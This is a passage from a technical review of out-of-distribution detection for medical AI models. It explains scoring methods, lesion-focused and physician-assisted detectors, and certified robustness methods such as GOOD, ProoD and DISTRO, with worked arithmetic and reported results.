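The background can distort a density model's score. Suppose an image has 10,000 pixels, and an unfamiliar lesion covers 100 of them, lowering the log-density by 1 for each. If the rest of the image is slightly smoother than usual and each of the other 9,900 pixels adds 0.02, the total rises by 98. The image with the lesion then gets a higher density than a typical training image. Density models are known to assign higher densities to OOD images than to in-distribution ones, and Anthony and colleagues cite studies that attribute this failure to backgrounds that dominate an image's low-level statistics.

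Reconstruction models learn to rebuild ordinary images from a compressed or noisy version. If x̂ is the rebuilt image and n the number of pixels, the score is the average squared error:

s(x) = (1/n) Σ_i (x_i − x̂_i)²

A detector that scores a scan by its average reconstruction error can miss a small unfamiliar structure, even when the model reconstructs that structure badly. If the structure covers 1% of the image and has ten times the usual error, the average rises by only 9%, and noise in a scan could raise it as much. A powerful model may also reconstruct the unfamiliar structure well, which leaves no extra error to detect.

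In the ink experiments, Anthony and colleagues also tested reconstruction with a diffusion model, which adds noise to an image and then removes it. When scored by squared pixel error, it was the only one of the 40 methods whose AUROC didn't drop for dissimilar colours in any of the three skin-image comparisons, possibly because it doesn't use the classifier's features.

### Disagreement between networks

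An ensemble is a set of networks that developers train separately for the same task. If p_m is the probability from network m, p̄ the average and M the number of networks, a common score is the standard deviation:

s(x) = √[(1/M) Σ_m (p_m − p̄)²]

Suppose five networks give a disease probabilities of 95%, 90%, 65%, 40% and 10% for one image, and 62%, 61%, 60%, 59% and 58% for another. The average is 60% both times. The standard deviation is 32 percentage points for the first image and 1.4 for the second, which all five networks score as ambiguous. Monte Carlo dropout is a variant that needs less computation. It runs one network several times, switching off a random part of it each time, and measures how much the outputs vary.

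In the 27-scan liver test, Woodland and colleagues scored each scan by averaging the standard deviation over all voxels. Dropout had an AUROC of 1.00, the highest of the methods they compared, while an ensemble of five had 0.96, no better than softmax confidence. The scan scores also tracked the size of the worst error in the outline very closely. With so few scans, a perfect result is weak evidence that dropout will catch the next failure. Neither method is simple to add to an existing product, because an ensemble needs several trained networks, and for dropout they had to train a new model.

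Disagreement between the networks is unreliable as a warning when they all make the same mistake. If none has a category for a disease and all have learned the same misleading resemblance, they will agree on the wrong answer.

### What a three-dimensional scan does to the arithmetic

A covariance matrix has one entry for every pair of features. With 100,000 features, a realistic number for a scan, it has ten billion entries. Inverting the matrix for one liver model took Woodland and colleagues 2.6 hours, and storing the result took 75.5 gigabytes.

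The distance was also useless for separating good liver outlines from bad ones, with an AUROC of 0.48. It averaged about 1,200 for training scans and about 1.5 billion for new ones, whether the model had outlined the liver well or badly. This happened because 337 training scans can vary around their mean in at most 336 independent directions. Almost any new scan also differs from the mean in some other direction, where the training scans don't vary, so the formula in effect divides by a number close to zero.

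Reducing the number of features before scoring solves much of this problem. One method, principal component analysis (PCA), keeps the directions in which the training data vary most. With 256 directions, the AUROC rose to 0.93, and scoring all 27 scans took under three seconds. The nearest-neighbour distance reached an AUROC of 0.87 on the full features and 0.94 after average pooling, which replaces neighbouring values with their mean.

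The results were less clear on other models. For one model tested on 352 scans, the nearest-neighbour distance raised the AUROC from 0.69 to 0.96 and cut the computing time from over an hour to seven seconds. But that AUROC depends heavily on the only three scans with outlines good enough to count as in-distribution. For a CT model, softmax confidence reached an AUROC of 0.72, while no distance method did better than 0.68.

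These figures are probably optimistic, because Woodland and colleagues report the settings, out of many, that did best on the test scans. They recommend choosing the settings on separate validation data. They also warn that a few PCA components may be enough for a large organ such as the liver but may lose the information that matters for a small tumour.

### Small lesions in an otherwise normal chest

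A scan of a patient with a clot in the lung looks much like a scan of a patient with lung cancer, apart from a small region, so averaging over the whole scan dilutes the difference. The detector in *Tumor-anchored deep feature random forests for out-of-distribution detection in lung cancer segmentation* (Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan, 2025) instead focuses on the regions where the model predicts a tumour.

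Their detector, RF-Deep, works with a finished segmentation model:

1. The model marks what it takes to be lung tumours.
2. The detector cuts four cubes, each 12.8 cm wide, around the marked areas.
3. It averages the features from five stages of the network within each cube.
4. A random forest, a set of 1,000 decision trees, estimates from these features the probability that the scan is OOD, and the detector averages the four estimates.

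Unlike the detectors described so far, the forest learns from examples of OOD scans. Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan trained a forest for each kind of OOD scan and recommend averaging the forests when a hospital cannot predict which kinds it will receive. They tested the method on 2,232 CT scans. The table gives the AUROCs for the averaged forests.

| Detector | Clot in the lung | Chest scan, no COVID-19 | COVID-19, absent from detector training | Kidney cancer |
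|---|---|---|---|---|
| RF-Deep | 0.937 | 0.928 | 0.947 | 1.000 |
| Mahalanobis, same network features | 0.873 | 0.845 | 0.712 | 0.992 |
| Energy | 0.886 | 0.893 | 0.895 | 0.958 |
| Softmax confidence | 0.886 | 0.866 | 0.894 | 0.957 |

All of these methods detect the kidney scans, which are far-OOD, fairly easily. The chest scans are near-OOD. RF-Deep and the Mahalanobis distance use the same network, so RF-Deep's better performance on the chest scans comes mostly from learning with OOD examples. Focusing on tumours helps less. A forest trained specifically for lung clots had an AUROC of 0.958 with cubes placed around the marked areas and 0.937 with cubes placed randomly.

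Output scores did worse because the model often assigned high confidence to tumours that were not there. Inside the marked areas, its raw scores averaged 2.6 for real lung cancers and 1.4 for scans with clots. The ranges overlapped (0.12 to 4.33 and 0.09 to 3.67), so no threshold could fully separate the two groups.

RF-Deep needs as few as 20 in-distribution and 20 OOD scans for training and adds about half a second to an 18-second analysis. It is less reliable on small findings, a weakness the headline AUROC does not show. When the model had marked less than about 4.3 cubic centimetres, the averaged forests wrongly accepted 69% of the scans with lung clots and 64% of those with COVID-19.

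The detector also raised false alarms on scans made with one group of CT reconstruction kernels, the settings that control how sharp or smooth a scan looks. When Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan left this group out of the detector's training, it flagged 43% of the group's lung cancer scans. They attribute this to other differences between the scans that accompanied the difference in kernel. Whatever the cause, the flags would send suitable patients' scans back for manual work.

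Sometimes the segmentation model marks nothing, so the detector has no region to examine. This happened in about a third of the kidney scans and a tenth of the scans with clots, but in fewer than three of the 98 lung cancer scans. Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan tried giving every such scan the maximum OOD score. That is sensible when every patient is known to have a tumour, but it would flag nearly everyone in a screening programme, where most people have none.

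### When simple measurements are enough

Fundus images are round and reddish with dark corners, whichever hospital takes them. This standardised acquisition makes gross errors easy to find. *A Comparative Study of Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection* tested whether a deep network finds them any better than simple measurements do. It compared VUNO's filter, which uses 39 such measurements, with ResNet18 on 61,143 images, and both had an AUROC of 1.000.

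The study presents speed as the main advantage of the simple filter, which took 31 milliseconds per image at its fastest, compared with 183 for the network on the same kind of processor. However, 173 of those 183 milliseconds were spent loading the network and the image, and a hospital service would normally keep the network in memory. Excluding loading, the network took 10 milliseconds and the filter 16. At full resolution the filter was slower, at 396 milliseconds against 229.

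Non-fundus images made up 96% of the external test set, so a program that rejected every image would have been 96% accurate. Two of the four external collections, the skin photographs and the endoscopy images, also appear in the study's list of training sources. The study reports that the external images were not used in training, but images from the same collections are a weaker test than images from a new source.

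The result still supports using a simple filter for misrouted files. The filter's measurements are easy to explain to a clinician, and it runs without special hardware. However, it can't identify unseen retinal diseases, because photographs of them have the same round shape and dark corners as other retinal photographs.

### Patient records with gaps

A patient record is a row of values such as age, diagnoses and laboratory results. Distance and density scores apply to it directly, but output scores often do not. *General OOD detection via model-aware and subspace-aware variable priority* points out that models predicting a quantity or the time until an event have no class probabilities from which to compute a softmax or energy score.

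Patient records also have missing values. *Deployment and validation of the CLL treatment infection model* describes a Danish model that uses 84 variables to predict infection or the need for treatment in patients with chronic lymphocytic leukaemia. When its developers connected the model to a hospital record system and checked it on 1,480 patients, key variables were missing far more often than they expected.

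Each missing value that software fills in with the mean moves a patient's record closer to the average, which can make an unusual patient look ordinary. Suppose two blood tests have the same means, variances and covariance as sharpness and contrast in the earlier example. A patient with values of 52 and 48 has a D² of 8.0, and the detector flags the record. If the second result is missing and the software fills in the mean, 50, D² falls to 2.3 and the detector doesn't flag the record.

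The detector could instead treat the gap as information. Clinicians order tests selectively, so a missing result may mean that nobody suspected the disease. But *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities*, a review, warns that a model using such gaps can become dependent on one institution's practice. Such a detector may flag every patient at a hospital that orders fewer tests, even though the patients are no different. Developers therefore have to test the detector at hospitals with different ordering habits and with values deliberately removed.

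Tabular foundation models pose a newer difficulty. They receive a table of labelled examples and predict the label of a new row without further training. Wu, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *CCD*, studied how these models handle rows from people or organisations absent from the table. On a dataset of gestures, one model's median confidence was 98% for known categories from familiar sources, 51% for the same categories from new sources, and 76% for an unknown category. A detector based on confidence would therefore flag known categories from new sources before it flagged the unknown category.

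Random test splits hide this problem because they put rows from the same source in both the examples and the test. When Wu and colleagues replaced familiar sources with new ones, the AUROC of each of the eight detectors they compared fell by 5 to 16 percentage points.

Their method removes one group of sources at a time from the existing table and scores its rows using the rest, to estimate which scores are normal for a new source from a known category. It then combines three distances with the model's confidence, giving less weight to distances that react strongly to new sources and to confidence that drops sharply on them. Across 14 tables, its AUROC was 7.4 percentage points higher than that of a nearest-neighbour detector tuned to tolerate new sources. The tables were general ones, so the gain for hospital records is unknown. The lesson about test splits still applies, because a product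 sold to a new hospital will be used only on patients who were absent from its development data.

### Asking a physician about a few cases

All these scores are fixed before the system is used in a new hospital. *CHILD* (Ye, Lu and colleagues, 2026) improves a detector during use by having a physician review some cases, at most 5% in the main tests.

Their method, CHILD, looks at all the scores so far and finds the cut that best divides them into a familiar and an unfamiliar group. It asks about images that fall just on the familiar side, where a wrongly accepted OOD image is most likely. It then stores the features of each reviewed image and adjusts the scores of later images that resemble one. Written so that a higher score means a more unusual image, the adjustment is

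s_new = s + β × [(c_out − c_in) + h]

Here c_out is the new image's similarity to the closest image that the physician placed outside the model's scope, and c_in is its similarity to the closest one inside. If the larger of the two is at least 0.8, h is +1 when the closest match is outside the scope and −1 when it is inside. If both are below 0.8, h is zero. Ye and colleagues set β to 0.08. An image with similarities of 0.9 to an outside case and 0.6 to an inside one has its score raised by 0.08 × 1.3, or about 0.10, without any change to the classifier.

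On two collections of skin photographs and two of tissue slides, CHILD raised the AUROC of the best existing detector from 0.755 to 0.819 and lowered its average FPR95 from 73% to 60%, a level at which a detector still accepts most of the OOD images. The improvement varied widely, with FPR95 falling from 51% to 22% on one set of tissue slides but only from 76% to 74% on one set of skin-disease photographs.

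Choosing cases carefully contributed little of the gain, most of which came from reusing the answers. When Ye and colleagues picked cases at random but kept the rest of the method, the average FPR95 was 62.5% and the AUROC 0.814. A hospital that wants a simple procedure could therefore pick cases at random and keep most of the benefit.

In their experiments, Ye and colleagues used the benchmarks' labels instead of answers from physicians, so every answer was correct and arrived before the next image. In a clinic, a biopsy result may take days, and a wrong answer would push the scores of all similar images in the wrong direction.

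### What counts as familiar to a foundation model

Using the detectors above requires knowing what data the model was trained on. This is often impossible with foundation models, which developers train on very broad data and then adapt to many tasks. If a company builds an eye-screening product on a vision-language model (one that handles both images and text) with undisclosed training data, nobody at the company can say whether those data included slit-lamp photographs.

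*Reflexive Guidance* (2024) notes that the usual definition of OOD, "outside the training distribution", is hard to apply to models with very large and varied training sets, and *OODBench* (2026) also calls the boundary ill-defined. The problem also affects testing. Anthony and colleagues left foundation models out of their comparison of 40 methods because these models had probably been trained on the public images used in the comparison, or on similar ones. A good result might therefore show only that the training data had included such images.

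A detector can instead define familiar inputs by a list of accepted categories. A vision-language model turns images and short texts into vectors that can be compared, so the detector can measure how well an image matches a text for each accepted category. *An Empirical Analysis of VLM-based OOD Detection* (2025) describes how some detectors also include texts for things to reject. If none of the accepted texts fits well, the image counts as OOD, regardless of what was in the model's training data.

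Yue and colleagues use a score of this kind. If m_j is the scaled similarity between the image and the text for category j, it is

s(x) = Σ_j m_j − 2 max_j m_j

The score is the sum of the other similarities minus the largest one. If an image's similarities to three categories are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, one category clearly fits and the score is −0.6. The score rises to 0.25 for similarities of 0.35, 0.30 and 0.30, where no category stands out. On the harder of two endoscopy datasets, this score alone had an AUROC of 0.82 with the DeiT network. Adding a Mahalanobis distance raised the AUROC to 0.86, but the false-positive rate at a 95% true-positive rate (FPR95) was still 52%.

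The wording of the texts affects the result. In *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Medical Vision-Language Models*, Ju, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested seven models and wrote more detailed texts that named the organ, the type of image and the appearance of the lesion. The added detail helped most in detecting changes in image quality or type. It did not consistently improve detection of everyday photographs, and Ju and colleagues attribute this to pre-training on medical images. A medical model, the natural choice for a hospital, may therefore be worse at rejecting such photographs.

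The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) reports that language models detect OOD text better after further training on in-distribution examples. This approach also requires someone to decide which examples count as in-distribution.

In medicine, a device's intended use can determine whether a case counts as in or out of distribution. The intended use is the task, patients, equipment and users that the manufacturer specifies. CHILD already works this way. Its physicians give a diagnosis or say whether the case is within the model's scope, and a list drawn up in advance converts the answer to "in" or "out", so they do not have to guess what the model was trained on.

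A list of diseases covers only part of an intended use. A photograph of diabetic retinopathy matches the text "diabetic retinopathy" even if it comes from an unapproved camera. Ordinary software can check the camera model and the patient's age, which are usually in the image file or the patient's record. Anthony and colleagues point out that ink marks and similar artefacts are not recorded there, so a detector must examine the image to find them.

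The intended use specifies where a model may be used but doesn't show that it works there, so the developer still has to collect validation cases from the specified patients and equipment. The developer can then fit a Mahalanobis or nearest-neighbour detector to the features of those cases instead of the training data, which are unknown. If the foundation model runs on another company's servers and returns only text, the developer cannot access its features and needs a separate network to compute them.

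A scan can fall outside a product's intended use but resemble the model's training data, or the reverse. A child's X-ray is outside the scope of a product for adults, even if the model learned from thousands of children's X-rays. An age check will stop it. An adult with a rare lung disease may be within the scope even if the model never saw a case. Accepting that adult's scan fits the intended use, but it is safe only if the validation cases included enough patients with the disease to show how the model performs on them.

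## What a worst-case certificate proves, and what it leaves out

A certificate is a proved bound on the detector's output for every input within a stated distance of a given one. There are too many such inputs to check one by one, so the proof has to cover them all at once. For example, a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 values, and if each value can stay the same or move one grey level up or down, the number of variants has 1,466 digits.

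The usual measure of distance is the ℓ∞ norm, the largest change to any single pixel value. When pixel values are scaled from 0 to 1, a radius ε of 0.01 allows every pixel to change by up to about 2.5 of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file. Few people would notice such a change, but a carefully chosen one can raise a classifier's confidence enough for an unfamiliar image to pass as familiar.

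### Pushing intervals through a network

*Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein, 2020) introduced GOOD (Guaranteed Out-Of-distribution Detection), which caps a classifier's confidence everywhere within a set distance ε of an unfamiliar image. It uses interval bound propagation. Each pixel enters the network as an interval, from its value minus ε to its value plus ε, and the method computes an interval for each unit that is certain to contain the unit's output.

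A unit multiplies its inputs by weights w, adds the results and adds a constant b. Its output is largest when every input with a positive weight is at the top of its interval and every input with a negative weight is at the bottom:

upper bound = Σ max(w, 0) × (upper input) + Σ min(w, 0) × (lower input) + b

The lower bound comes from swapping the upper and lower inputs. For example, a unit with weights 2 and −1, no constant, and both inputs equal to 0.5 has an output of 0.5. If ε is 0.1, each input lies between 0.4 and 0.6, so the output lies between 2 × 0.4 − 0.6 = 0.2 and 2 × 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.8. A ReLU leaves this interval unchanged because both ends are positive. Each later layer takes the previous layer's intervals as its inputs, and bounding the whole network this way takes about as much computation as running it normally.

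The interval always contains the true output, but it can be much too wide. Suppose two units each copy the same pixel, which lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and a third unit subtracts one copy from the other. The third unit's output is always 0, but interval bound propagation treats the copies as if they varied independently and gives −0.2 to 0.2. This excess width builds up from layer to layer and can make the bounds useless in a deep network. GOOD therefore uses fairly shallow networks and trains them to keep the bounds tight.

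### From intervals to a cap on confidence

GOOD uses the softmax score, s(x) = 1 − confidence, so an upper bound on confidence gives a lower bound on s(x). If that lower bound is above the threshold τ, the detector flags every image within the radius.

Softmax depends only on the differences between raw scores, so GOOD bounds those differences. If u_kl is the upper bound on raw score k minus raw score l, and u_kk is zero, then

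confidence ≤ max_k [1 / Σ_l exp(−u_kl)]

Suppose a two-category classifier computes raw scores of 3h and 2h, where h is the output of the unit above and lies between 0.2 and 0.8. The first score exceeds the second by h, which is at most 0.8, so the first category's probability is at most 1 / (1 + e^−0.8), or 69%. The second score is lower by at least 0.2, so the second category's probability is at most 45%. The classifier's confidence therefore cannot exceed 69% for any image within the radius. GOOD subtracts the scores before bounding the difference because bounding each score separately would allow a difference of 3 × 0.8 − 2 × 0.2 = 2, which would raise the cap to 88%.

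A classifier with ten categories always has at least 10% confidence in its top choice. If no raw score can exceed another by more than 1, that confidence can be at most 23%, but it can reach 94% if the difference can be as large as 5. Bitterwolf and colleagues give the example of a chimpanzee photograph, which belongs to none of their classifier's ten categories. They prove that changing each pixel by up to 0.01 cannot raise the confidence above 22.7%.

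A proven upper limit on confidence is a valid certificate whatever its value. For example, a proof that confidence stays below 98% can be correct, but it doesn't prevent the system from accepting the image.

### Easy and hard guarantees

GOOD is trained to classify familiar images and, at the same time, to lower the caps on a large collection of unrelated photographs. The number after the name is the percentage of unrelated photographs that receive the worst-case penalty. GOOD100 applies the penalty to all of them, while GOOD80 exempts the 20% with the highest caps in each batch. The exempted photographs often resemble familiar images.

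The main comparison is with Outlier Exposure, which also trains on unrelated photographs but doesn't account for small changes to them, and ACET, which trains on photographs that an attack has altered. The table gives AUCs as percentages. The adversarial AUC uses the worst score an attack found for each OOD image, and the guaranteed AUC uses the proved worst-case score. CIFAR-10 contains small photographs in ten categories, CIFAR-100 contains similar photographs in other categories, and SVHN contains photographs of house numbers.

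| In-distribution data | OOD data | Detector | Clean AUC | Adversarial AUC | Guaranteed AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (ε = 0.01) | CIFAR-100 | Outlier Exposure | 92.4 | 11.0 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10 (ε = 0.01) | CIFAR-100 | ACET | 90.7 | 74.5 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10 (ε = 0.01) | CIFAR-100 | GOOD80 | 85.6 | 48.2 | 42.3 |
| CIFAR-10 (ε = 0.01) | CIFAR-100 | GOOD100 | 70.0 | 54.7 | 54.2 |
| SVHN (ε = 0.03) | CIFAR-100 | Outlier Exposure | 100.0 | 60.2 | 0 |
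| SVHN (ε = 0.03) | CIFAR-100 | GOOD100 | 99.0 | 97.7 | 97.3 |

A guaranteed AUC of 0 means that no useful lower bound has been proved, not that the detector fails. Outlier Exposure does fail, with an adversarial AUC of 11.0%, because the attack found actual images that defeat it. ACET may be quite robust, but a better attack might lower its adversarial AUC of 74.5%. GOOD80's true worst-case AUC lies between its guarantee of 42.3% and its adversarial AUC of 48.2%, and no attack within the radius can push it below the guarantee.

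On its own, 42.3% is a poor result. A detector that gave every image the same score would get 50%, because the usual formula counts a tie as half a success, and no attack could lower that 50%. GOOD80 is better than such a detector only because it also does well on unaltered images.

GOOD100 shows that a stronger guarantee can worsen detection on clean images. Its collection of supposedly unrelated photographs included some objects from the ten familiar categories. Forcing low confidence on these objects also lowered confidence on the familiar images, and the clean AUC fell to 70.0%.

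The near-perfect guarantee for house numbers was easier to achieve because photographs of animals look nothing like digits. Bitterwolf and colleagues also trained a classifier on handwritten digits and allowed changes of up to 0.3 per pixel. GOOD100 had a guaranteed AUC of 99.4% on everyday photographs but only 3.3% on handwritten letters, although its clean AUC on the letters was 99.0%. The allowed change was very large, and even people find some letters hard to tell from digits. But an unseen retinal disease on a good fundus photograph is closer to the letters than to the everyday photographs, so a hospital should not expect a near-perfect guarantee for such a disease.

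### A separate network for the proof

In GOOD, one network has to classify images and also be simple enough to certify. Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, split the work. Their system, ProoD, has an ordinary classifier of any design and a small second network, the discriminator, which estimates the probability q that an image is in-distribution. If the classifier gives category k a probability c(k) and there are K categories, the final probability is

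p(k) = q × c(k) + (1 − q) / K

When q is near zero, the answer is close to an even split over all the categories, however confident the classifier was. Since c(k) can never exceed 1, a bound on q is enough to cap the confidence:

confidence ≤ 1/K + (1 − 1/K) × q_max

Here q_max is the upper bound on q within the radius, computed by interval bound propagation. With ten categories and a q_max of 0.2, confidence cannot exceed 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 28%. The proof doesn't involve the large classifier and needs only one bound, whereas GOOD needs one for every pair of categories.

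Meinke and colleagues train the discriminator on equal numbers of familiar and unfamiliar images, in effect assuming that half of all inputs are OOD. To correct for this, they add a constant Δ to its raw output, which multiplies the odds that an image is familiar by e^Δ. For CIFAR-10 they chose Δ = 3, which fits a setting where about one input in 21 is OOD. The correction loosens the certificate. For example, a q_max of 0.2 means odds of 1 to 4. Multiplying those odds by about 20 gives 5 to 1, which raises q_max to 0.83 and the cap on confidence from 28% to 85%.

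On CIFAR-10, ProoD classified 95.0% of images correctly, about the same as Outlier Exposure. With CIFAR-100 as the OOD data, its clean AUC was 89.8%, its adversarial AUC 46.8% and its guaranteed AUC 46.1%. A better proof could therefore raise the guarantee by at most 0.7 points. GOOD80, which Meinke and colleagues retrained with the same unrelated photographs, had a similar guarantee of 47.1% but only 87.4% accuracy. ProoD thus largely avoids the loss of accuracy that was a serious obstacle to using certified models.

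Most of ProoD's ability to recognise unfamiliar images comes from the part without a certificate. On its own, the discriminator had a clean AUC of 62.9% on the CIFAR-100 images, not far above chance, and larger discriminators did not help. The guarantee also weakens as the in-distribution data become more varied. With the hundred categories of CIFAR-100 as in-distribution data and CIFAR-10 as OOD data, the guaranteed AUC was 17.3%. With larger photographs of nine types of animal as in-distribution data, it was 57.5% for flowers and 65.7% for cars.

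A manufacturer could add a certified discriminator to an existing product. When Meinke and colleagues attached theirs to a finished classifier without retraining it, the guaranteed AUC was 44.7%, compared with 46.1% with retraining. They still needed a large set of unfamiliar images to train the discriminator, and a medical developer would have to decide which images to use.

ProoD also has a second proof, for inputs far from the training data. Meinke and colleagues force all the weights in the discriminator's last layer to be negative. As an input is scaled up indefinitely, q then falls to zero and the final probabilities approach an even split, under a mild condition that held wherever they checked it. This avoids the overconfidence that Hein and colleagues proved for ordinary ReLU networks. The guarantee could matter for extreme laboratory values, although the experiments used only images.

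### Smoothing with random noise

Interval bounds become too loose for large networks, so some researchers obtain certificates by adding noise to the input. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) describes the basic method, randomised smoothing. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and takes a majority vote. A small change to the original image shifts the distribution of noisy copies only slightly, so it cannot change the vote much.

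If the winning category has a probability p above one half, the vote cannot change for any alteration smaller than the certified radius

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, R is 0.25 × 1.28 = 0.32. This radius uses the ℓ2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values. Changing 25 values by 0.1 each gives a distance of 0.5. So does changing all 150,528 values of a 224 by 224 colour image by 0.0013 each, a third of one grey level.

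Carlini and colleagues used a ready-made diffusion model to remove the noise before the image reaches the classifier, which needs no special training. On ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, their system gave a correct and certified answer for 71.1% of images at a radius of 0.5, but for only 13.1% at a radius of 3.

The calculation is slow. Each ImageNet photograph required classifying 10,000 noisy copies, which takes about four hours on one graphics processor at the reported 1.5 seconds per copy. Each CIFAR-10 image required 100,000 copies, which would take two minutes. A prediction without a certificate needs far fewer copies. However, the proof covers only the vote over noisy copies, so a hospital that ran the classifier once per scan to save time would be using a system without a certificate.

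Denoising can also damage good images. *Beyond Classification* (Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues, 2025) applied it to unaltered photographs before passing them to a vision foundation model. The model did as well as before with little noise, but with a lot of noise it lost 14% to 33% of its performance on classification, segmentation and image retrieval, and up to 57% on depth estimation. In one picture the denoiser removed a boat, and the segmentation came out empty. A developer using this method on scans would first have to show that it doesn't remove small lesions.

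### DISTRO and its confidence bound

*Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (Franco, Korth and colleagues, 2023) applies smoothing to OOD detection. Its system, DISTRO, puts a diffusion denoiser in front of ProoD's classifier and keeps ProoD's discriminator. It therefore has two certificates, one from interval bounds in the ℓ∞ norm and one from smoothing in the ℓ2 norm.

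The smoothing certificate starts from the average confidence over the noisy copies, p. Because each copy's confidence lies between 0 and 1, the average cannot rise faster than √(2/π)/σ per unit of distance. Over the certified radius σ × Φ⁻¹(p), the σ cancels, and the bound is

confidence ≤ p + √(2/π) × Φ⁻¹(p)

| p | Certified radius (σ = 0.12) | Bound on confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.015 | 0.65 |
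| 0.60 | 0.030 | 0.80 |
| 0.66 | 0.049 | 0.99 |
| 0.70 | 0.063 | 1.12 |

When p is above about 0.66, the bound exceeds 1, the maximum for any probability, so it gives no information. This happens with the most dangerous OOD images, those the model is already confident about. The radius also differs from image to image, so the certificates do not all cover the same set of changes.

Franco and colleagues had to decide what to do with images for which p is one half or less. They gave these a score of zero, the lowest possible confidence, on the grounds that the limit on the rate of change does not hold there and the score has no bound. Their own proof contradicts this. It uses only the fact that confidence lies between 0 and 1, and never the size of p. The condition that p exceeds one half is needed only to make the certified radius positive. For any image and any distance r, the same argument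 gives

confidence ≤ p + √(2/π) × r/σ

The difference affects the results. Suppose an OOD image has a p of 0.45 and a familiar image has a p of 0.60, with σ = 0.12. The proof does not rule out that a change of size 0.03 could raise the OOD image's p to 0.45 + 0.20 = 0.65, above the familiar image's, so a worst-case measure should count this pair as not guaranteed. DISTRO's scoring gives the OOD image 0 and the familiar image its upper bound of 0.80, so the pair counts as a success.

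Removing the zeros would not be enough, because DISTRO also replaces the scores of familiar images with their upper bounds. The bound increases with p, so ranking images by either gives the same order, apart from ties among the zeros. The ℓ2 "guaranteed" AUC is therefore close to an ordinary AUC for smoothed scores on unaltered images. GOOD and ProoD keep the actual scores of familiar images and raise only those of OOD images, which is a much harder test.

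This affects how one should read DISTRO's main result. With CIFAR-10 as in-distribution data, its ℓ2 guaranteed AUC, averaged over several OOD collections, was 88.97%, compared with 52.36% for ProoD. In the ℓ∞ norm the two were nearly equal, at 59.53% and 59.56%, as expected from systems that share a discriminator. Franco and colleagues warn against comparing figures across the two norms. The results for ATOM, a detector trained on attacked images, are another reason for caution. Its ℓ2 guaranteed AUC was 97.15%, but an ℓ∞ attack cut its AUC to 44.65%, and smoothing certified none of its classifications of familiar images. These results don't strictly contradict each other, because the two norms allow different changes, but they are unusual for a detector with a strong guarantee.

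DISTRO seems to resist attacks better than ProoD, with an adversarial AUC of 83.24% compared with 64.22%. The 83.24% was measured in experiments, and a stronger attack could lower it.

One could repair the ℓ2 measure by using one distance for all OOD images and leaving familiar images unchanged. Franco and colleagues suggest a radius large enough to contain every ℓ∞ change of 0.01, which for these images is √3,072 × 0.01 = 0.55. With σ = 0.12, the formula would then add 3.7 to every OOD image's confidence and prove nothing. Their sampling also could not certify a radius that large, because even if all 10,000 noisy copies agreed, the certified radius would be only about 0.38.

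### At a threshold a hospital could use

A hospital has to choose a threshold, and a guaranteed AUC can look respectable even when no usable threshold has a guarantee. Suppose the confidence of every OOD image is capped at 85%, while 70% of familiar images have a confidence above 85% and 95% have one above 60%. The guaranteed AUC is 70%. But to accept 95% of familiar images, the hospital would have to set the threshold at 60%, and the caps do not rule out that every OOD image would be accepted too. To guarantee that every OOD image is rejected, it would have to raise the threshold to 85% and refer 30% of familiar images to a person.

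ProoD's results follow this pattern. The guaranteed FPR95 is the proven upper limit on FPR95 when each OOD image can be altered by any amount within the radius. All figures are percentages.

| In-distribution data | OOD data | Guaranteed AUC | Clean FPR95 | Guaranteed FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 46.1 | 48.0 | 99.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 53.3 | 9.1 | 100 |
| Nine types of animal | Flowers | 57.5 | 18.5 | 100 |
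| Nine types of animal | Cars | 65.7 | 0.0 | 100 |

ProoD rejected every unaltered photograph of a car in the test, but its certificate does not rule out that it would accept all of them after a tiny change. The attack did make ProoD accept all the cars, so the weak guarantee is not due to loose mathematics. Meinke and colleagues say that no method they tested, including their own, gave a useful guarantee on FPR95. The discriminator alone did better, with a guaranteed FPR95 of 63.7% on the cars, but it accepted 51.7% of them even without an attack.

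With CIFAR-10 as in-distribution data, DISTRO accepted an average of 5.29% of unaltered OOD images. Its guaranteed FPR95 was 67.86% in the ℓ2 norm and 100% in the ℓ∞ norm. With CIFAR-100 as in-distribution data, both guaranteed figures were 100%. Even at face value, 67.86% means that the detector could accept about two in three OOD images. The scoring problem makes that figure doubtful as a worst case, and it may also explain why so many of the ℓ2 figures for other detectors are exactly 100%. If more than 5% of in-distribution images score zero, a threshold that accepts 95% of them has to accept every image.

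### Work since 2023

One search of preprints from 2025 and 2026 found no new OOD detector with a certificate against small changes to the input, which is only weak evidence that none exists. The search did not cover trials on medical images. GOOD, ProoD and DISTRO were developed on digits and everyday photographs, and none of the three papers reports a test on medical scans.

Recent work has tried to make detectors more robust without proving a guarantee. *HALO* (2025) changes the training objective to make a detector harder to attack. *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio, 2026) leaves the trained network unchanged. Its method scores 25 noisy copies of each image, takes the median, and raises the score of images that already look familiar if their copies also agree. Under the strongest attack reported on CIFAR-10, this raised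 one detector's AUC from 17.86% to 58.81% and added about two milliseconds per image. More noise gave more protection but lowered the AUC on unaltered images, from 91.15% with the smallest amount tested to 58.84% with the largest.

Such results are useful, but they depend on the attack used. Meinke and colleagues re-examined published versions of ATOM and ACET that had near-perfect reported results under attack. On one task, a better attack reduced the AUC of both to 0.2%, even with a smaller radius than the original.

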